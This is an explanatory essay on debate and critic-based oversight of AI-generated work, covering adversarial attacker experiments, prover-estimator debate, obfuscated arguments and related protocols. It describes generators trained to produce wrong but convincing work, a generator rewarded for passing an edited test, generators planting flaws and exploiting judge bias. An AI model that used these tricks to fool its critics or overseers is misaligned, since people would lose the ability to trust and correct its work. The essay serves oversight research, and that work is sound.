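| Experiment | Source of labels | Attacker | How could a flaw that the critic always misses come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math with helpful and sneaky roles | Answer key | Trained to be wrong and convincing, plus separate attackers | A wrong final answer |
| Math with a solver and translator | Answer key | Trained to be wrong and convincing, with the right answer supplied | A wrong final answer |
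| Biographies | Wikipedia | The generator itself, with no reward for being wrong | The check of every fact after training |
| Code | Tests that the critic proposes and a program runs | The generator itself, with no reward for being wrong | Failures on separate benchmark tests |
| Math with voting | The model's own majority answers | The generator itself | Wrong answers on benchmarks, but not during training |
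| Puzzle with an editable test | The returned test and the origin of the work | The generator itself, with a reward for passing the altered test | A run of the original test |
| Written proofs | Extra checking by models | The generator itself | Further checking, if it finds the flaw |

Even the strongest attackers in the table had limits. Kirchner and colleagues' attackers began each attack from the same initial model and used one training method for a few thousand steps. They couldn't use the critic's weights to search for inputs it would misjudge. The researchers recommend adding attacks that do this, and note that a decade of work on defending image classifiers against such attacks has had limited success.

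Grading against answer keys also misses some flaws. In the math experiments, a solution with a false step counted as correct if the final answer was right, which can happen when two mistakes cancel. The critic learned to accept such solutions. This hardly matters to a user who needs only the number, but it would be dangerous to accept a proof with a false step or a program that passes its tests by luck.

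### What a rising attack cost can show

Answer keys make these experiments possible, but they also exclude most of the flaws that would test the pessimistic argument. A large enough critic can solve a grade-school problem itself and reject any solution with a different answer, without finding the mistake. It can also catch errors in a biography if it can look up the facts, and in an altered test if it can see the original. No computational lower bound stops every critic of feasible size from detecting a wrong answer in these tasks.

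The results still matter, because a trained critic can also miss flaws that another critic of the same size would catch. The experiments show that retraining can reduce this problem, sometimes substantially. The 1/100 critic stopped losing to all three attackers after one round of retraining, with no change in size. This is a reason for optimism about pull requests whose flaws eventually show up in tests or use.

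Very small critics come closer to testing the limit. A critic with a thousandth of the generator's computation may be unable to solve some of the problems or follow some of the solutions. If certain mistakes were beyond any critic of that size, developers checking against the answer key would find wrong solutions that kept passing however many rounds they ran. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain the failure of their 1/10,000 critic. But the same pattern would appear if training had simply failed to improve the critic, and five rounds are too few to show that the pattern is permanent.

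A rise in the training needed to fool a critic can also be misleading. Suppose a generator has three tricks for getting wrong work accepted. It uses the first in 1 of 100 drafts, the second in 1 of 10,000 and the third in 1 of a million. Retraining can teach the critic to catch the first two, but no critic of its size can catch the third. With 256 drafts per training step, the generator finds the first trick almost immediately. Once the critic has learned to catch it, the generator needs about 39 steps to find the second, and after that about 3,900 steps to find the third.

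The effort needed for an attack rises a hundredfold in each of these rounds, as it would if the critic were on its way to catching everything. It then stops rising because further retraining has no effect on the third trick. If each attack were stopped after 8,000 steps, the generator would produce the third trick only about twice on average, probably too rarely for training to reinforce it. The critic would appear secure, but a generator that trained for much longer could still learn to beat it.

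## Can a critic win without locating the flaw?

A critic that can't find a flaw may still have good reason to think there is one. In the factoring argument, a fast test shows that at least one of the interval claims is false, although nobody can say which. Prover-estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, lets the critic use this kind of knowledge. The critic gives a probability that each part of the work is right, and the generator has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. A generator that doesn't know where its own flaw is can't do this reliably, so the critic can avoid losing without finding the flaw either.

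### The protocol

The paper calls the generator the prover and the critic the estimator. A debate goes like this:

1. The generator claims that its work is sound, and the critic gives a probability p that this is true.
2. A random draw comes out "true" with probability p. If it matches the generator's claim, the generator earns a small reward.
3. The generator says whether p is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims under a rule that both sides accept. For example, the claim might hold if all the subclaims are true, or if most are.
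4. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one affects the others.
5. Another random draw makes each subclaim true or false according to those probabilities, and the rule turns the results into an answer for the claim. If such answers tend to differ from p in the direction the generator predicted, the critic has contradicted itself and the generator gains. If they tend to differ in the other direction, the generator loses.
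6. The generator picks one subclaim to debate next, and the critic's estimate for it becomes the new p.
7. After the last split, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

The generator's reward in each round after the opening one is

stake · s · (m − p)

where s is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The value of m is 1 if the draw makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces the draw. The critic gets the same amount with the opposite sign.

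In earlier forms of recursive debate, the critic had to choose which subclaim to attack. Here the generator chooses, and the critic only has to be reasonable about its uncertainty.

### One flaw among four subclaims

Suppose the generator's case for a pull request requires four subclaims to be true. Both sides know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. The critic assigns a probability of 0% to the whole claim and 75% to each subclaim.

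The critic also has to specify how the four subclaims depend on each other. If they were independent, each with a 75% chance of being true, there would be a 32% chance that all four are true, which contradicts the 0. Instead, the first subclaim is true with probability 3/4. If it is true, the second is true with probability 2/3. If both are true, the third is true with probability 1/2. If all three are true, the fourth must be false. Once one subclaim is false, the rest must be true.

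The generator now picks a subclaim. Because the subclaim is probably true, the generator bets that 75% is too low. It gains 0.25 of the stake three times out of four and loses 0.75 of it the fourth time, so its average gain is zero. Betting "too high" would also average zero.

Hiding the flaw again in the next round doesn't help the generator. The chosen subclaim has a 1 in 4 chance of containing the flaw, so if the generator splits it into four in the same way, each part has a 1 in 16 chance of being false. After five rounds, the critic's doubt about each part is 1 in 1,024. With q subclaims per round, the doubt is 1/q after one round, 1/q² after two, and so on. This shrinking doubt defeated the critic in recursive debate because the critic had to guess which subclaim to follow, but here the generator has to guess instead.

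*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the more familiar example of a pull request that puts all the logic for some task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but whoever wrote it is unlikely to know where they are. The critic can assign low probabilities to the generator's claims about the function, and the generator cannot show that any particular probability is unreasonable. The generator can respond by writing better code or by supplying tests that justify a higher probability.

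### Why the critic can't just doubt everything

A protocol would be useless if the critic could reject all work by giving low probabilities. Increasing the stakes each round prevents this. If a small error in the subclaims can cause an error at most ρ times as large in the main claim, the stake has to grow by a factor of ρ each round.

Take ρ = 4 and two rounds of splitting. The stakes are 1/64 for the opening draw, 1/16 for the first split, 1/4 for the second and 1 for the human's verdict. Suppose the pull request is sound, the generator can support every subclaim, and the critic dishonestly gives the work a probability of 0. This saves the critic the 1/64 that it would otherwise have paid in the opening draw. It then has three options:

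- It can tell the truth about the first set of subclaims. These then imply that the work is sound, which is off by 1 from its opening estimate, and it loses 1/16.
- It can stay consistent by misjudging the first subclaims, but at least one of its estimates must then be wrong by 25 percentage points or more. The generator picks that one. If the critic now tells the truth, it loses 1/4 of the stake of 1/4, which is again 1/16.
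- It can stay consistent twice, in which case some estimate in the second set must be wrong by at least 6.25 points. The human's verdict exposes this, and the critic loses 1/16.

So the critic loses four times as much by lying as it saves, wherever it gives up. The protocol's completeness guarantee is that an honest generator can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against a critic of any size, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. The guarantee requires an argument that isn't too sensitive to small errors and a generator that can answer every subclaim correctly.

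Soundness works the other way round. For every generator, there is a critic that holds the generator's average reward below

(share of its answers that are right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small allowance for error. A generator that is wrong 20% of the time therefore earns at most about 80% of what an honest one can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two results into a theorem about equilibria. Roughly, if suitable arguments exist for all but 1% of the questions, then a generator at equilibrium gives wrong answers to fewer than 5% of them.

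The theorem also lets developers check whether training worked by measuring the generator's average reward. If that reward is close to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, the generator's answers are mostly right, and if training has failed, the reward falls below a known threshold. In ordinary retraining, by contrast, a critic that does no better than guessing could mean either that the work is perfect or that it has flaws the critic can't find. The generator's reward is informative only when the critic is close to its best reply, because the generator can also earn a high reward against a weak critic.

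### The size of the critic

The proof builds the critic from the generator it will face:

1. Start by treating all 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims as equally likely.
2. Look for a test, made from a few calls to the generator, that gives different average results on the critic's probabilities and on the real answers.
3. Shift the probabilities to reduce that difference.
4. Repeat until no such test is left.

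By then, nothing the generator can compute will tell it, on average, where the critic is wrong. A standard result about this kind of step-by-step correction limits how many rounds it takes, so the finished critic is a circuit of size

O( q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η² )

where n is the length of the question in bits. Each gate of the circuit may call the generator.

The exponential factor comes from representing a probability for every combination of answers. It is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so q has to stay small and the debate needs more rounds instead. The critic's effort is comparable to the generator's, as the paper describes it, only in how the two grow. With q = 4, n = 1,000, d = 3 and η = 0.01, the formula gives about 1.5 trillion gates before any constant factor. A real critic might need far fewer, because this is an upper limit from a proof that covers every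 possible generator.

A bigger problem is that nobody can carry out the construction, because the second and third steps need the real answers to the subclaims, which take exponential computation to find. The proof shows that a critic of this size exists, but developers would still have to find one by ordinary training.

### Which arguments are stable enough

ρ measures how delicate an argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the critic's probability for each subclaim leads to an error of at most ρ · ε in the implied probability for the main claim.

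Suppose people accept that a drug works if more than half of 90 trials found a benefit, and 60 did. To overturn the conclusion, at least 15 of those 60 have to be wrong. If the critic wrongly doubts each of the 60 by 5 percentage points, it has 300 points of doubt to distribute. Every scenario that overturns the conclusion requires at least 15 wrong trials, so the critic can make the conclusion look at most 300/15 = 20 points less likely than it is. This is four times the doubt about each trial, so the argument is 4-stable (ρ = 4). If only 46 trials had found a benefit, ρ would be 46, because a single wrong trial would be enough to overturn the conclusion, and the same 5-point doubts could remove all confidence in it.

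Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to a sensitivity analysis that medical researchers already run on meta-analyses, dropping one study at a time to see whether the conclusion holds. They think it is reasonable to distrust an argument that needs exact probabilities for claims people can judge only roughly.

The example also shows that two requirements of the protocol conflict. Having 90 trials makes the conclusion robust, but a critic that tracks every combination of 90 answers would be impossibly large. The generator would have to group the trials into a few subclaims and split those again later, and each extra round multiplies the sensitivity.

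### The error in the earlier version

The first version of the paper, from 2025, had a mistake in its main theorem. That version defined stability by how much the critic could change the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the mistake.

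The difference can be very large. Suppose nine subclaims are all true, the main claim needs a majority of them, and the critic can get away with 5 percentage points of unjustified doubt about each. Under the old definition, the critic could not doubt any subclaim by more than 5 points, even after learning that the others had failed, so the chance of five or more failures would be at most about 1 in 30,000.

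But the critic can predict that subclaims fail together. It can assign 91% probability to everything being fine and 9% to exactly five randomly chosen subclaims failing. Each subclaim then has a 5% chance of failing, as before, while the main claim has a 9% chance. A generator that can challenge only one subclaim at a time finds no error larger than 5 points. Here ρ is 9/5, or 1.8, and the corrected stakes account for this.

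The repair makes the protocol more demanding for honest generators. Brown-Cohen and Irving had described a stable argument as one where 90% confidence in each subclaim should produce, for example, 95% confidence in the main claim. They relied on combining many independent pieces of evidence by majority vote, which reduces errors at each step. Under the corrected definition, a critic can always assign its entire 10% of doubt to a scenario in which all the evidence fails together, so no such argument can guarantee more than 90% confidence in the main claim.

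### The price is rejecting delicate arguments

If a conclusion needs all q subclaims to be true, then ρ equals q. Mathematical proofs have this form, and so does the claim that every function in a program is correct. Splitting such an argument in half 20 times gives ρ = 2 and d = 20, which reduces an honest generator's guaranteed reward to 1/2²¹, less than one two-millionth. A critic would get about the same reward by guessing at each split in the same tree, so developers gain nothing by using the protocol.

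The protocol can't distinguish a sound argument of this kind from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both to be safe. Barnes made this point in a comment on the 2025 version. She was impressed by the theory but wrote that it didn't solve the examples in her original post. A judge can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and she had never claimed otherwise. Her question was how to tell the honest arguments in that group from the dishonest ones, because there might be no other honest arguments.

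She saw two possible solutions. Perhaps people rarely need such arguments, because a more robust one usually exists for anything the debaters know, as may have been true in her own experiments. Otherwise, someone would have to design a protocol that detects whether the debaters would recognise which branch holds a flaw. For example, a mathematician can quickly say whether a proposed lemma about prime testing is right, but can't say which interval contains a factor. The current protocol doesn't use this difference.

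For code, a set of tests will often be the more robust argument. The critic may doubt that any single test proves much, but many tests that would fail for different reasons can together justify a high probability that the code is correct. This works less well when one rare input can do all the damage. The generator also has to convince a human that the tests are independent, as it claims. Twenty tests that share a mistaken assumption about a library provide little more evidence than one, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how a judge could check for independence in general.

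### What happens to the lower bound

Prover-estimator debate doesn't break any computational lower bound. The critic in the factoring argument never finds the factor. It uses the fast test to establish that the main claim is false, then spreads the probability of error over the intervals, which takes almost no computation.

In the harder case, the critic can't even tell flawed work from sound work, as with the table of security keys that may come from a secret seed. If 5% of such tables are flawed, a well-calibrated critic gives every table a 95% chance of being sound. These estimates are accurate on average but have zero advantage. A company could use them to decide whether to accept any tables at all, but not to choose between two tables.

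In a debate, the generator would have to support its claim that a particular table is sound. Nothing in the table shows that the numbers are random, so even an honest generator has no good argument, and the critic can safely give the claim a low probability. The protocol then rejects both sound and flawed tables. The generator could avoid this by changing the design, for instance by having each installed copy of the program draw its own random numbers, so that nobody needs to trust a table. Calibrated doubt thus shifts the burden of proof to the generator, which no longer gains from a flaw that no critic can detect, though some good work is rejected too.

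### When the generator knows more than the critic

All of this depends on the critic knowing about as much as the generator. Suppose the generator planted the flaw in the third of the four subclaims. The critic still gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. The generator picks the third, says the estimate is too high, and gains 0.75 when the human finds that the subclaim is false. With one round of splitting and ρ = 4, an honest generator gains only 1/16, so planting a flaw and then exposing it would gain 12 times as much as doing good work.

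The critic in the proof avoids this trap because it can call the generator. It can see which subclaim the generator would pick and adjust its estimate before the generator can exploit it. A commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what happens if only the generator knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that the protocol needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows", where B is the critic. Letting the critic read the generator's reasoning would help, as would using similar models for both roles. He expected the protocol to fail if the generator were a much stronger or very different model.

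This seems to conflict with the results of Kirchner and colleagues, whose critic stopped becoming more robust when it was as large as the generator. Their critic only gave a score and couldn't question the generator, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But nobody has tested whether similar models help in this protocol as much as the theory suggests.

The theorem also assumes that the generator's messages depend only on the question and the debate so far. It doesn't cover a generator that still has private information from when it wrote the work, such as a random seed. A copy of the generator without the seed wouldn't help the critic.

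### The generator goes first

In this protocol, the generator first commits to a strategy and then the critic replies, which reverses the order in prover-verifier games. The proof requires this order because it constructs the critic from a fixed generator. Completeness isn't affected, because an honest generator does well against every critic.

The guarantee therefore applies to a critic fitted to the current generator and may not survive the next one. Consider the simplest version, in which a human judges the claim directly without any splitting, and take ρ = 4. The opening draw has a stake of 1/4 and the verdict a stake of 1. The last generator's work was sound 95% of the time, and the critic still gives everything 95%. A new generator can do one of the following:

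| Generator's new behavior | From the opening draw | From the verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound 95% of the time | 0.2375 | 0 | 0.2375 |
| Always sound, says "too low" | 0.2375 | 0.05 | 0.2875 |
| Sound 80% of the time, says "too high" | 0.2375 | 0.15 | 0.3875 |

The generator does best against the old critic by producing flawed work more often. Once the critic adjusts to the 80% rate, the same generator earns only 0.2, while one whose work is always sound can earn 0.25.

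This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to the critic for every update to the generator. Calibrated doubt still requires adversarial retraining, but it makes the goal more achievable, since the critic has to learn how often each kind of claim is wrong and can leave some flaws unfound. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a critic will keep working on future models once its training stops. A critic that commits first would be better for that purpose, if a good enough one exists.

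### Two protocols that don't rely on calibrated doubt

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, presents an earlier protocol that avoids obfuscation by giving up splitting. The generator has to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a human to judge. The paper shows that an honest side can then win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that takes exponentially many.

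In the factoring example, this defeats the dishonest generator. A full argument that RSA-2048 has no factors would have to rule out so many candidates that their count has more than 300 digits, and nobody could write it. The honest argument relies on the fast test and is short enough to write out.

The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that the generator has to write out its full argument. For a pull request, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, it would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If the argument has a million steps, the generator has to produce all of them for every pull request, including the sound ones. Splitting was attractive because a debate needs to expand only one small part of the argument. Doubly-efficient debate also doesn't help with conclusions that a model reaches from experience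 and can't write out as steps.

Li and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the corrected theorem, have since proposed a protocol in which the critic again looks for flaws. The generator splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic can then either show that the argument is too sensitive, which makes the generator lose immediately, or pick a subclaim to debate further. If the argument is stable, the critic picks the subclaim at random with well-chosen probabilities, as in the published papers' example.

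The odds depend only on the rule and the generator's stated answers, so the critic can work them out without knowing the truth. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, about 190 debates are enough to expose a false claim with 95% probability. Needing that many debates is a limitation if each one requires an expert's verdict, but the critic no longer has to represent every combination of answers.

The new protocol also has a stronger guarantee. For each individual question, honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. The prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average over many questions, with a critic fitted to one generator. A critic that has learned the right odds could in principle face later generators without retraining, although it would still need to debate competently.

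| Protocol | What the critic does about a flaw it can't see | What an honest generator must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Reads the full argument | Every step, written out |
| Prover-estimator debate | Gives calibrated probabilities | A stable argument whose subclaims it can answer |
| The protocol of Li and colleagues | Samples subclaims, or objects that the argument is too sensitive | A stable argument whose subclaims it can answer |

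The last two protocols handle the same class of problems, and both require arguments to be stable. If an argument is stable, its conclusion can be false only when a fair share of the evidence is wrong, so a critic that samples the evidence will find a false piece in reasonable time. Flaws are hard to find only in delicate arguments, which both protocols reject without settling whether they are right. Calibrated doubt lets a critic win against a hidden flaw, but this depends largely on the stability requirement.

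### Can training produce such a critic?

Jacob Pfau, another commenter on the 2025 post, asked whether the theorem might be too weak to matter in practice, because it shows only that a small critic exists. This concern is worth taking seriously because gradient descent missed a rule in the parity experiments that a short program finds easily. A critic in a real debate would have to learn calibration from the rewards, which include human verdicts on only the final claims.

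*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies the learning problem in a model where the debaters don't know what standard the judge applies. They start with a set of possible standards and learn from the judge's verdicts on a series of questions, without ever seeing the correct answers. The paper constructs cases in which opposed debaters can never learn to answer correctly, although cooperating debaters learn to after a fixed number of mistakes. Opposed debaters try to win the current argument, which can keep them from asking the judge the questions that would teach them the most.

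A judge's mistakes can multiply the debaters' mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every question, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues show that for any constant D above 1, there are debate problems that lead to D mistakes with a perfect judge and on the order of D · k mistakes with k wrong verdicts. With D = 10, a judge who errs on 1% of questions could lead the debaters to err on roughly 10% of them. These are worst cases, and the model uses yes-or-no verdicts, without the probabilities and growing stakes of prover-estimator debate.

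But the growing stakes could make judging errors more damaging. With ρ = 4 and two rounds of splitting, the human's verdict counts 64 times as much as the opening draw. Suppose people systematically overrate claims that sound positive. The generator writes the subclaims and picks which one to debate, so it can steer the debate to a subclaim where the human's opinion contradicts the rest of the argument. The critic then loses either for disagreeing with the human or for being inconsistent. If the generator can predict an error of two percentage points, it gains 0.02, more than the 1/64 it earns for a right answer. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big problem, and thought that better protocols might resist some kinds of it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that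 training explores enough strategies.

Experiments with language models have barely begun. Guan and Hou (2026) describe the experiment in *When Debate Fails* as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning. The models debated claims of the form "this is the correct answer" about multiple-choice questions on long passages from the QuALITY dataset. The generator and critic started from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge. The critic trained after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's labels. The generator trained after every fifth batch.

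Neither the critic nor the generator learned much. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the generator's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the generator's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The critic's estimates stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage.

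Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient training can learn, and say the failure isn't just a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the generator hardly changed during training and so never became the kind of opponent the theory is about. They also list small models, shallow debates and incoherent subclaims among the likely causes. Since their setup failed to learn even without any attempt at obfuscation, the experiment couldn't test whether calibrated doubt defeats obfuscation. They don't think the result refutes the protocol either.

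Still, it shows how much the theory assumes. A critic can be calibrated about subclaims only if they are clear enough to be true or false, and the generator's rewards are meaningful only once it produces such subclaims. Guan and Hou suggest training the critic on a cleaned-up set of subclaims first and letting the two models compete only once the critic's estimates are stable.

Irving considers most debate experiments since 2020 too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and he wants datasets built to provoke them. Pfau proposed one in which debaters argue about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. Only the debaters, not the judge, can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different, valid proof, so checking each step for errors won't expose the lie. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent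 evidence for that would look like.
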